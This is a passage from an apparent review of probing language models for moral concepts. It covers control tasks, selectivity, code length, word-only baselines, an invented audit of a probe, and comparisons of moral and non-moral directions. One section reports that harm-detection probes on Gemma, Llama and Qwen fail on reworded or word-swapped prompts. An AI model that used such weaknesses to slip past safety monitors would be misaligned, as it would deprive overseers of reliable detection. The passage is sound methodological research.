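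Zou and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness using 64 harmful instructions from one collection and 64 ordinary ones from another. It classified more than 90 percent of held-out instructions correctly in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. They took this as evidence that the model has a consistent internal concept of harmfulness. But the two collections probably differ in style as well as in harm, and a probe can use either difference to classify them. The next section covers harm probes on texts with matched word counts, which reduce this problem.

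### Comparison with truth, place, date and sentiment

The table below collects the main moral and harm results.

| What the labels mark | Measure | Score | Comparison in the same study | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts people approve of | correlation with ratings | 0.78–0.79 | random verbs | Schramowski and colleagues |
| Right or wrong conduct (ETHICS) | correct choice in a pair | 84% | none | Schramowski and colleagues |
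| Right or wrong conduct (ETHICS) | accuracy | 85% | power, probability, risk | Zou and colleagues |
| Right or wrong conduct (ETHICS) | AUC | 0.833 | 112 other tasks | Kantamneni and colleagues |
| More pleasant scenario (ETHICS) | correct choice in a pair | 74%, one component | none | Freire and colleagues |
| Moral foundation of a Reddit post | median AUC | 0.56–0.61 | social conventions as contrast | Yu and colleagues |
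| Acceptable or unacceptable act | accuracy | 100% | framing of the question | Shi |
| Harmful or safe statement | layers with at least 75% accuracy | 28% in larger models | "ttt" in place of "not" | Sadiekh and colleagues |
| Harmful or ordinary request | accuracy | over 90% | none | Zou and colleagues |

Like the 84 percent figure, AUC is a share of pairs ranked correctly, so an AUC of 0.833 is nearly the same result, although the two texts in each ETHICS pair share most of their wording. BERT in 2021 and Gemma-2-9B in 2025 therefore did about equally well on commonsense morality, even though Gemma is much larger.

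Keller and Eisenmann describe a truth probe that classified 94 percent of statements correctly in Llama-3-8B. Gemma's AUC corresponds to an accuracy of about 75 percent on single texts, which is the better figure to compare with that result because classifying single texts is harder than choosing within a pair. The truth probe's statements were unambiguously true or false, and the ETHICS examples are also supposed to be clear cases.

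Place and date probes have R² values of 0.88 to 0.91 in Llama-2. The closest moral equivalent is about 0.61 for BERT, which is the square of the moral direction's correlation with human ratings. But the place and date probes were trained on thousands of labeled names, while the moral direction came from a short list of verbs in an older model, so the method could account for most of the gap. Sentiment and morality both scored 100 percent on matched sentences in OLMo-2 1B, so there was no gap between them.

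*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that six scientific topics were linearly separable in 11 models. Prompts for step-by-step reasoning or aligned behavior made the separation clearer, even when the content stayed the same. Studies that prompt the model to consider morality, as Zou and colleagues did, may therefore get higher scores than studies that use plain text.

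Only a few of these studies allow a direct comparison between moral and non-moral concepts. Zou and colleagues used the same method for both, and Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method and model. In both studies, morality scored below most of the non-moral concepts, but the datasets differed in difficulty. Reblitz-Richardson also matched the size and design of the datasets, which makes the comparison much fairer.

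## Which controls show that a probe has found more than words and chance?

No single control can show that a probe has found more than words and chance, because a probe can score well on new sentences for several uninteresting reasons. It may have memorized which words go with which label, it may be using information that was in the words before the model processed them, or it may be detecting phrasing typical of one dataset. Most controls for these possibilities come from research on grammar, but they work for moral probes with some changes.

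### Random labels for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve by memorizing words. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. The probe took the activation for one word in a newspaper sentence and predicted which of 45 tags applied, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

The control task assigns a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and gives every occurrence of that word the same tag. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags in training, so the probe has to learn each word's tag separately. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

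| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large multilayer probe are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the multilayer probe memorizes words so well that its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Making the probes smaller raised selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the usual way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably raise selectivity in the multilayer probes.

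A selective probe can still rely on vocabulary. Suppose a model stores "betrayed", "robbed" and "humiliated" close together because all three are unpleasant. A moral probe could then learn the group from a few examples. With random labels, which would split the group, the probe would have to learn each verb separately. It would therefore be highly selective even if it only detected unpleasant words.

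### Why the labels must repeat

Many later studies give a random label to each whole input instead. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks this way, but their description leaves out the repetition that makes the tasks informative. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way task for 13 language models and got an average accuracy of 33 percent. *To See or To Please* (2026) did the same for 1,000 inputs to three models that process images and text, and got an average accuracy of 48 or 49 percent.

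These results were almost certain in advance, because a probe trained on coin-flip labels does no better than chance on unrelated new sentences, as the second section explained. For a yes-or-no probe, chance is 50 percent, and subtracting that from the real accuracy adds no information. Random halves of one set have no systematic difference, so the control does not answer the objection that a probe can separate any two sets of inputs, although *To See or To Please* used it for that purpose. Random labels on whole inputs are still a useful check for errors, because a score well above chance would point to duplicates in the test set or a fault in the code.

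A control task for moral sentences needs a feature that recurs across sentences, and the verb is a natural choice. The researcher collects many sentences for each verb and flips a coin to choose each verb's label, so all the sentences with "lied" get the same one. Each verb should appear in both the training and the test set. The highest expected score is the share of test sentences whose verb occurred in training, plus half of the rest. If 90 percent of the test sentences have a verb from the training set, the maximum is 95 percent.

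A second version keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the sentences that share a verb. If 18 of 20 sentences with "lied" are labeled as wrong acts, 18 still are after the shuffle, but they are a random 18. The real probe's advantage over this control measures what it detects beyond each verb's usual label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used both versions with positions in a model's written reasoning instead of verbs, because the label was more common at early positions. All 50 of its main probes beat the shuffled control, with an average AUC advantage of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

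If a moral dataset has 60 verbs and the activations have 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe can probably memorize a label for every verb, and selectivity will be near zero whatever the model represents. A linear probe could not do this with Hewitt and Liang's newspaper text, which had far more distinct words than ELMo's activations had dimensions. Researchers can prevent memorization from helping by testing on verbs that were absent from training. Accuracy on random verb labels then drops to 50 percent, and the researcher can see how much of the accuracy on moral labels remains.

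### Objections to selectivity

Selectivity depends on the model as well as the probe, so it can rank probes wrongly. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared two ordinary probes with prompting as ways to get parts of speech out of GPT-2. For prompting, they trained a short sequence of vectors to put in front of the text so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag. They also applied all three methods to a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, to measure how much each method could learn by itself.

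| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 19.8 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 38.8% | 48.8% | 40.8 |

Always guessing the most common tag gives 12.6 percent accuracy, so prompting learned almost nothing without the trained model. But it had the lowest selectivity of the three. Its accuracy on the random tags fell from 74.5 percent with the trained model to 7.7 percent with the random copy, so the higher score depended heavily on what GPT-2 had learned. Training evidently makes words easier to tell apart, which also makes their tags easier to memorize.

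Comparisons between layers have the same problem. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than probes on its first (96.6 against 97.2 percent) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), and suggested that word identity is harder to decode from the second layer. A moral probe's selectivity could likewise rise from layer to layer because word identity becomes harder to decode, without any change in how the model represents morality.

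Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the aim of selectivity altogether. They define what a probe should measure as the mutual information between the label T and the activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. The difference between them is the information the activation carries about the label. An imperfect probe tends to underestimate this information, so in their view researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also see no reason to penalize memorization, which is a large part of knowing a language.

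Under their definition, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentences themselves, because different sentences practically always produce different activations. Asking whether the activations contain moral information is therefore the same as asking whether the text does.

Pimentel and colleagues propose measuring how much information is lost when a fixed vector for each word replaces the activation. For English parts of speech, the total uncertainty about the tag, H(T), was 3.61 bits. The remaining uncertainty was 0.23 bits with BERT's activations and 0.39 bits with fixed vectors, so context contributed only 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the total. The estimated gain was negative in six of eleven languages, although the true gain cannot be negative. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) explains that the estimate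 is off by the difference between the two probes' fitting errors, so it is reliable only if both probes fit about equally well.

The criticism is right about information, but a linear probe tests only whether a weighted sum can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues recognize this and call for a rigorous measure of how easily a probe can extract information.

### Networks without training

A researcher can also run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe does as well there, training did not produce the structure it detects. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, found a clear case of this in a network that designs molecules. They trained linear probes to predict eleven chemical properties from the network's activations for 32,054 molecules. The probes scored well, and probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance.

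The study then ran the same molecules through a copy of the network with random weights. For drug-likeness, R² was 0.581 in the untrained copy and 0.586 in the trained network. Training raised no score by more than 0.036 and slightly lowered the score for molecular size. Only the trained network produces useful molecules, so training had an effect that these probes do not detect. The study used only one random copy, but differences this small are unlikely to become important with another.

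If a moral probe also succeeded on an untrained model, it would show only that the words and the architecture together make the labels decodable. The six foundation probes of Reblitz-Richardson pass this test, since their average accuracy was 51 percent on untrained OLMo-2 1B. But this version of the test is lenient because, in a model with random weights throughout, the vectors for "betrayed" and "robbed" have nothing in common, so a probe trained on one cannot generalize to the other. Passing may show only that the trained model has learned which words are similar.

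A stricter version keeps the trained word vectors and randomizes the layers above them. Voita and Titov did this with ELMo in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Their probe for parts of speech was 91.3 percent accurate on the word vectors alone, 95.7 percent after random layers and 97.8 percent after trained ones. Adding random layers, which mix in information from neighboring words, helped about twice as much as training those layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends reporting a model's gain over such randomized copies instead of over guessing, and uses 100 copies to measure how much the baseline varies.

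A probe can score high even on a fully random model if its training and test items share words. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports scores of 0.86 to 0.89 on numerical comparisons before the model had any training, apparently because the probe learned a value for each number from its token. Verbs that recur in a moral dataset could have the same effect.

Training matters for some properties. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) tested whether small models represent who did what to whom. Probes scored 36 to 45 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer when the layers were trained, and 24 to 26 when they were random. The word vectors are the same for "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog", so any difference must come from the layers. Many moral judgments depend on these roles, so a moral probe tested on such sentences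 could show a real contribution from training.

### Classifiers that see only the words

A lexical baseline shows how well a classifier can do without the language model. A common choice is naive Bayes, which counts how often each word or short word sequence occurs in each class of training texts and combines these counts to classify new texts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used an even cruder input, sequences of three to five characters.

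Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, applied this baseline to harm probes. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish one collection of harmful prompts from one of ordinary prompts, using the last token's activation in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same collections exceeded 98 percent. Naive Bayes reached 84 to 100 percent on the same data, with most results above 95 percent.

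A probe can match the baseline's score while using different cues, so Wang and colleagues tested the probes on other collections. One probe for Gemma-3-27B, trained to separate the ForbiddenQuestions collection from ordinary instructions, detected none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It may have learned to distinguish questions from instructions, in which case it would classify a harmful instruction as harmless.

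In one control, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and the number of words the same, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of the edited prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded those prompts so that they no longer had the original form, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes also depended on individual words, flagging as harmful 40 to 80 percent of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process".

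This is strong evidence that these probes learned phrasing and vocabulary, but weaker evidence about what the models represent. The training data contained no harmless prompts with the typical form of a harmful one, so the probes never had to tell the two apart. When asked directly, three of the models classified 96.5 to 100 percent of the original prompts correctly, which Wang and colleagues take as proof that the models understand harmfulness. But the test did not include the edited prompts, and the original ones can be classified by their wording alone.

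Probes can also do much better than word-based classifiers. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four language models for three things a request might require: outside information, further processing, or an action that changes something. They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One stated that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asked for that number. It sounds as if it needs a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. The table gives the share of requests for which all three predictions were correct.

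| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58–62% |
| Two word-based classifiers and a sentence-embedding model | 83–86% | 36–39% |

The probes beat the baselines by about 9 points on ordinary requests and more than 20 on misleading ones, so they used information that the baselines did not. But the probes scored over 30 points lower on the misleading requests than on the ordinary ones, so surface cues also contributed to their ordinary scores.

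The training data may explain why these probes did better than the harm probes. In half of the examples used by Choo and colleagues, each scenario appeared in all eight combinations of the three requirements, so the topic was a poor predictor of the label. A harm dataset could likewise include "How to make a bread" alongside "How to make a bomb". In moral research, Reblitz-Richardson built pairs that share a verb but differ in motive or context. A word-based classifier reached only 63 percent on these pairs.

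### How few examples are enough

Probes that all reach 100 percent accuracy can still differ in how many training examples they need. A probe should need far fewer examples to learn a concept that the model represents clearly than to learn arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang found that training on fewer sentences lowered accuracy much more on random tags than on real parts of speech.

Voita and Titov turned this into a single number. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, transmitting that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9.

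The receiver doesn't have the trained probe either, so the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block costs the full price. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything so far, and continue. The total is the online code length:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label, from the probe trained on all earlier blocks),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum runs over all later examples.

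The invented example below compares two concepts, each with 64 labeled sentences. The second and third columns give the typical probability of the correct label.

| Sentences in block | Easy concept | Hard concept | Bits, easy | Bits, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| 17–32 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
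| 33–64 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 6.1 | 19.5 |

A probe trained on 32 sentences would probably score 100 percent on either concept, but the hard concept's code is three times as long.

In Voita and Titov's experiments, code length distinguished real tags from random ones in a case where accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's word vectors, a multilayer probe scored 93.7 percent on real parts of speech and 96.3 percent on random tags, but the real tags took 173 kilobits to encode and the random tags took 302. Either set would take about 5,100 kilobits without a probe. Code length also separated trained from random layers more clearly than accuracy did. Accuracy was 97.8 percent for the trained layer and 95.7 percent for the random one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

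A second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, agreed with the first. The results were stable across random seeds and ten probe designs, while accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten designs.

Code length does not distinguish morality from vocabulary, because a label that marks the phrase "living room" would have a very short code. Code length also depends on how the researcher trains the probe. But it could rank Reblitz-Richardson's six moral and six non-moral concepts, which all reached 100 percent.

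### An audit of an invented probe

Suppose a researcher reports a moral probe with 96 percent held-out accuracy on a model with 2,048 dimensions. The dataset has 60 verbs with 20 sentences each, and half of the 1,200 sentences describe wrong acts. For each verb, 18 of the 20 sentences have the same label. For example, sentences with "lied" usually describe wrong acts, but the one about the gunman does not. The researcher chose 240 sentences at random for testing and trained the probe on the other 960. All numbers are illustrative.

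| Control | Test sentences | Moral probe | Control result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label per sentence | random | 96% | 50% |
| Random label per verb | random | 96% | 98% |
| Real labels shuffled within each verb | random | 96% | 88% |
| Random label per verb | unseen verbs | 85% | 50% |
| Trained word vectors, random layers | unseen verbs | 85% | 74% |
| Naive Bayes on word sequences | random | 96% | 91% |
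| Naive Bayes on word sequences | unseen verbs | 85% | 61% |
| Naive Bayes on word sequences | misleading wording | 70% | 25% |
| Code length with random layers | none | 380 bits | 540 bits |

The probe scores 50 percent when whole sentences are given random labels, so there is no sign of duplicates or faulty code. When each verb is given a random label, it scores 98 percent, which is 2 points higher than with the real labels (a selectivity of −2). The probe could therefore have memorized a label for every verb, though this doesn't prove that it did.

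A probe that memorized the usual label of each verb would classify 90 percent of the sentences correctly. This probe classifies 96 percent correctly, so even if all its errors were on the exceptions, such as the lie to the gunman, it must be right on at least six in ten of them. The shuffled control, at 88 percent, supports the conclusion that the probe uses more than the verb.

The researcher next divides the verbs into five groups, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every verb has been tested. Accuracy falls to 85 percent. This figure better measures what the probe has learned in general, because memorizing verbs no longer helps.

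The probe is 74 percent accurate on unseen verbs when the layers above the trained word vectors are random. Training those layers adds 11 points, so most of the probe's success comes from similarities between words. The researcher should repeat the test with several random copies of the layers, since a single copy could give unusually high or low accuracy.

Naive Bayes comes within 5 points of the probe on the random split but reaches only 61 percent on unseen verbs. That gap overstates what the probe has found, because the probe can use the similarity between the word vectors for "swindled" and "cheated", which word counts don't capture. The control with random layers also uses these vectors, so its 74 percent is the harder baseline to beat.

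The researcher then writes new sentences with misleading wording, such as "She killed the engine" and "He let the old man sign away his house". Naive Bayes classifies 25 percent of them correctly, and the probe classifies 70 percent correctly. The probe uses more than the words, but its drop from 85 percent suggests that it also relies on them.

Finally, the researcher computes the code length for the 960 training labels, which would be 960 bits without a probe. It is 540 bits with random layers and 380 with trained ones, so training the layers also reduced the number of examples the probe needs.

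The researcher can now claim 85 percent accuracy on unseen verbs instead of 96 percent overall, with 11 of those 85 points coming from the trained layers. A probe for unpleasant events might pass every step with similar scores, because most of the wrong acts in such a dataset are also unpleasant. To rule that out, the researcher would have to run the same tests on probes for non-moral concepts.

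## Do moral concepts stand out when other concepts are probed the same way?

Moral concepts are no easier to decode than non-moral ones when researchers probe both in the same way. But the directions for different moral categories partly resemble one another, while the directions for six non-moral concepts do not. The resemblance could be specific to morality, or it could occur with emotional language or with any six concepts from one domain. Existing experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities. Most of the evidence comes from two papers by Reblitz-Richardson, from June and August 2026.

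### When each concept becomes decodable

The June paper follows OLMo-2 1B through early training. Ai2 published 37 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the first 36,000 training steps, one every 1,000 steps. At each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on four sets of sentence pairs:

- **Moral vocabulary:** 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".
- **Sentiment:** 210 pairs that differ in one adjective, such as "excellent food" and "terrible food".
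- **Moral meaning in context:** 200 pairs in which the same act is right in one sentence and wrong in the other.
- **Syntax:** 210 pairs such as "She handed the finished report" and "She handed finished the report".

The onset is the first checkpoint where accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 70 percent. The last two columns below give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only individual words, and the probe's final advantage over that classifier.

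| Concept | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Word-only baseline | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral vocabulary | 1,000 | 96% | 86% | 10 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 98% | 80% | 18 |
| Moral meaning in context | 5,000 | 77% | 63% | 14 |
| Syntax | 6,000 | 77% | 59% | 18 |

The onsets of the four tasks come in the same order as their word-only baselines. A random order would match the baselines one time in 24, so this could be a coincidence, but a plausible explanation is that a model learns which words are alike before it learns how words combine. Reblitz-Richardson therefore attributes the order to vocabulary rather than morality.

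The gaps between onsets are also uncertain. The onset for moral vocabulary came one checkpoint before the onset for sentiment, on a single random split of the data. For moral meaning in context, two random splits gave an onset of 4,000 steps and two gave 7,000, and the onset for syntax falls between these values. By the end of training, moral vocabulary had the smallest advantage over its baseline, but that baseline was 86 percent, which left little room for improvement.

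### Moral meaning that depends on context

The context pairs are the best evidence in either paper that a moral probe detects more than loaded words. Both sentences in a pair describe the same action, and one or two other words determine whether it is right. There are 50 pairs of each of four constructions:

| Construction | Action | Words that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | lying to one's parents to … a younger brother | protect / humiliate |
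| Target | giving the last loaf of bread to a … stranger | hungry / wealthy |
| Consequence | keeping a secret to keep a sister … | safe / hurt |
| Role | a judge accepting a gift to free a … prisoner | innocent / guilty |

The two sentences in each pair must share at least 60 percent of their content words, and neither may contain any of 47 strongly loaded words such as "murder" or "torture". A word-only classifier still reaches 63 percent, because some of the words that distinguish the two sentences recur in other pairs.

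To rule out reliance on those words, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no distinguishing words with the others. On the fully trained model, the probe averaged 85 percent accuracy across the four constructions (range 80 to 91), almost as high as the 86 percent it reached when all four were in the training set. The word-only classifier fell to 60 percent. The role pairs are the hardest to classify by words alone, at 57 percent, but a probe trained on the other three constructions classified 81 percent of them correctly.

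Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral meaning from context, but the word-only classifier is a weak baseline because it cannot use similarities between words. A probe that detects unpleasant words could transfer from "humiliate" to "hurt" and "guilty" without using context.

The target pairs are evidence against this explanation, because the right act often has the less pleasant word, such as "hungry" instead of "wealthy" or "shivering child" instead of "bored heir". A detector of unpleasant words would tend to get such pairs backward. So if the transfer scores count reversed answers as errors, the probe must also be using something else. Running the same test with trained word vectors and random layers, the control described in the previous section, would show how much context contributes.

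This ability also appears earlier when measured by transfer accuracy, which rose from 55 percent at the start of training to above 70 percent by step 3,000 and leveled off at about 82 percent by step 9,000. The first table shows a later onset, at step 5,000, probably because it averages over all layers, including those that represent context poorly.

Sentiment can depend on context too. "The plot was unpredictable" is usually praise, while "The steering was unpredictable" is a complaint. The June paper includes no pairs like this, so it cannot show whether models learn to combine words about conduct any earlier or better than words about films and cars.

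### Noise as a measure once accuracy saturates

The moral vocabulary probe reached about 95 percent accuracy by step 4,000 and then hardly changed. To detect later changes, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the test activations and recorded the critical noise, the smallest standard deviation of the noise that pushes accuracy below 60 percent.

Adding noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of an activation changes its distance from the probe's hyperplane by a random amount, also with standard deviation σ. If every test sentence lies a distance m on the correct side, accuracy under noise is

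Φ(m/σ),

where Φ is the bell-curve function from the second section. This equals 60 percent at σ = m/0.253, or about 4m. Critical noise is therefore roughly four times the typical distance between the activations and the hyperplane.

Critical noise is sensitive to the scale of the activations. If all of a layer's activations doubled, its critical noise would double too, even though the layer would still represent the same things. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of an activation value grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. Measured by raw critical noise, late layers appeared 7 to 15 times as robust as early ones for much of training, and robustness appeared to fall from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer to the same size, the ratio between late and early layers was about 2, and the fall over time disappeared (13.8 at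 step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000).

One difference remained after rescaling. Three copies of an early checkpoint received further training on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on writing by Darwin. Moral probes on all three peaked at 74 or 75 percent accuracy. The copy trained on repeated statements tolerated the least noise, with a rescaled critical noise of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. It differed from the copy trained on fables by an estimated 0.44, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

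Critical noise could in principle distinguish moral concepts from others that a probe decodes equally well. But the June paper reports it only for the two moral sets, so there are no sentiment or syntax figures for comparison.

### Comparing directions instead of accuracies

In the August paper, Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions of the twelve probes from the first section, all of which had reached 100 percent accuracy. Six of the probes were for moral foundations and six were for non-moral concepts. For each set of six, the paper reports the average cosine similarity over the 15 pairs of directions.

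The average would be close to 1 if the model had a single detector for moral content, because all six moral directions would be nearly the same, and close to 0 if it represented the foundations as unrelated concepts. The third row shows a variant in which the non-moral probes all used the same 40 neutral sentences instead of their own matched ones.

| Six directions | Mean cosine | Typical angle | Share of the leading component |
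|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | 0.26 | 75° | 39% |
| Non-moral concepts, matched neutral sentences | 0.013 | 89° | 18% |
| Non-moral concepts, shared neutral sentences | 0.53 | 58° | 61% |

The average cosine between the six moral foundation directions is 0.26, which rules out both a single detector and six unrelated ones. If each direction were the sum of a component shared by all six and a component of its own, the shared component would account for 26 percent of its squared length. The directions are therefore mostly different from one another. The average cosine was similar in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, at 0.19 to 0.24 depending on the layer.

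The figure of 0.013 shows that the probing procedure does not by itself produce similar directions. Probe failure cannot explain the low figure, because all the non-moral probes were accurate.

An average cosine near zero could result from strong positive and negative similarities cancelling out. Whether "formal" or "informal" counts as the positive class is arbitrary, and swapping the two reverses the sign of every cosine involving that direction. If we reversed three of the six moral directions, their mean cosine would drop from 0.26 to −0.05 without any real change in the geometry.

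The last column of the table rules this out, because the leading component's share does not depend on signs. The share is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of cosines, divided by six, and it is at least (1 + |c|)/6, where c is the cosine of any one pair. For the non-moral concepts, the share is 0.183 to three decimal places, and 6 × 0.183 = 1.10, so no pair of their directions has a cosine beyond about ±0.10. The least similar moral pair at the same layer, care and authority, has a cosine of 0.19, so every moral pair is more similar than every non-moral pair.

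### Why shared neutral sentences give a cosine of one half

The figure of 0.53 is close to what geometry predicts for concepts that have nothing in common. Let a and b be the average activations for two concepts, and n the average for the neutral sentences that both probes use. Suppose the three are at right angles and have length 1. The mean-difference directions are then a − n and b − n, with

(a − n)·(b − n) = n·n = 1,

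and each has a length of √2. Their cosine is 1/(√2 × √2) = 1/2. The two directions are similar only because both point away from the same neutral sentences.

The moral probes avoided this problem because each foundation had its own neutral sentences. But the problem does affect the paper's attempt to replicate the result with other texts. Reblitz-Richardson computed mean-difference directions in the larger OLMo model from five Moral Foundations Vignettes per foundation, using one shared neutral baseline. The mean cosine was between 0.42 and 0.62, depending on the layer. Six unrelated concepts could have given the same result, so this does not replicate the shared moral component.

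The same experiment raises a more serious doubt. Directions for the same foundation from the vignettes and the original sentences had cosines of only 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). By the same method, directions for different foundations within the original sentences had a mean cosine of 0.41. The care direction is therefore typically closer to the fairness direction from the same dataset than to the care direction from the other dataset.

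Five vignettes give a noisy direction, and the shared baseline inflates the figure of 0.41, so the true gap is probably smaller. The cosines across datasets are also well above the chance level of about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. But the researcher would have to compare them with mismatched pairs, such as care from one dataset and fairness from the other, to show that they reflect particular foundations.

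### How reliable is the shared component?

Reblitz-Richardson tested the stability of the directions by resampling each foundation's 32 training pairs 200 times. From layer 6 upward, the new directions nearly always had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original. This overstates their stability, since each resample reuses many of the original sentences.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) has a stricter test. It splits ten speakers into two halves and uses each half's recordings to derive a separate set of emotion directions in a speech model. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, compared with 0.60 between anger and surprise. The two happiness directions had a cosine of 0.60, compared with 0.59 between happiness and surprise. When the directions came from all ten speakers, the shared voices accounted for about a third of the apparent similarity between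 emotions.

Moral sentences from a single source could have the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidate sentences from the author's examples, and automated filters selected among them. If that model tends to write about wrongdoing in a dramatic style, the style would add a common component to all six foundation directions. The August paper describes a cosine of 0.22 to 0.27 as a lower bound, because an earlier dataset with worse neutral sentences gave higher values. But shared writing habits would also raise the cosine, so the true figure could be lower.

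The comparison with non-moral concepts covers only one model, OLMo-2 1B. The shared moral component also appears in two other models, but both come from Ai2 and have at most seven billion parameters. Both papers are by one author, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison. The method also affects the result. At the first layer, the moral cosine was 0.41 for mean-difference directions and 0.22 for probe weights.

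The similarities between particular foundations seem to reflect shared subject matter. At the last layer, authority was closest to loyalty (0.42) and then to liberty (0.39). Liberty and authority often conflict as values, but sentences about oppression and about defying a superior both concern power. The foundations did not group as moral foundations theory predicts, but the paper's test could not have given a significant result even if they had, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three.

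Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 300 moral dilemmas, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. About 12 percent of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4 percent for planes of unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson attributes most of the rest to a representation of moral conflict. But the dilemmas are short stories, while the foundation probes were trained on plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson found that this difference in style explained why the two sets of directions clustered apart. Probes for pairs of non-moral concepts, such as past tense combined with plural subjects, would show how much overlap to expect without any conflict.

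### Emotional charge and other kinds of value

Sentences about betrayal and cruelty are more upsetting than sentences about greetings, so the common component could represent emotion. The August paper calls this the main open question. Including sentiment among the non-moral concepts doesn't settle it, because a component shared by emotional concepts shows up only when at least two of the six are emotional.

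The directions in the paper allow a simple check. Suppose each moral direction has a cosine of a with an emotion direction. If we remove that part from every moral direction, the mean cosine becomes

(0.26 − a²) / (1 − a²).

With a = 0.3 this is 0.19, so most of the similarity would remain. With a = 0.51 it is zero, so emotion would explain all of the similarity. A first test could use the sentiment direction, although a direction based on several emotions would be better.

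There is reason to expect some overlap between moral and emotion concepts. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), models rated an act as more acceptable when the narrator of the moral case was given a positive emotion, and less acceptable when the emotion was negative. Up to 20 percent of yes-or-no verdicts changed even though the act stayed the same.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found that the overlap extends to truth. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported 175 statements about values, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. Scores along this direction had a correlation of 0.96 with scores along a direction for pleasant and unpleasant words. For simple statements about alphabetical order, the correlation with scores along a true/false direction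 was 0.995. The model was about to give a verdict in all these tasks, so the direction may mostly represent an upcoming "yes" or "no", and a base model that only reads a sentence might not have it.

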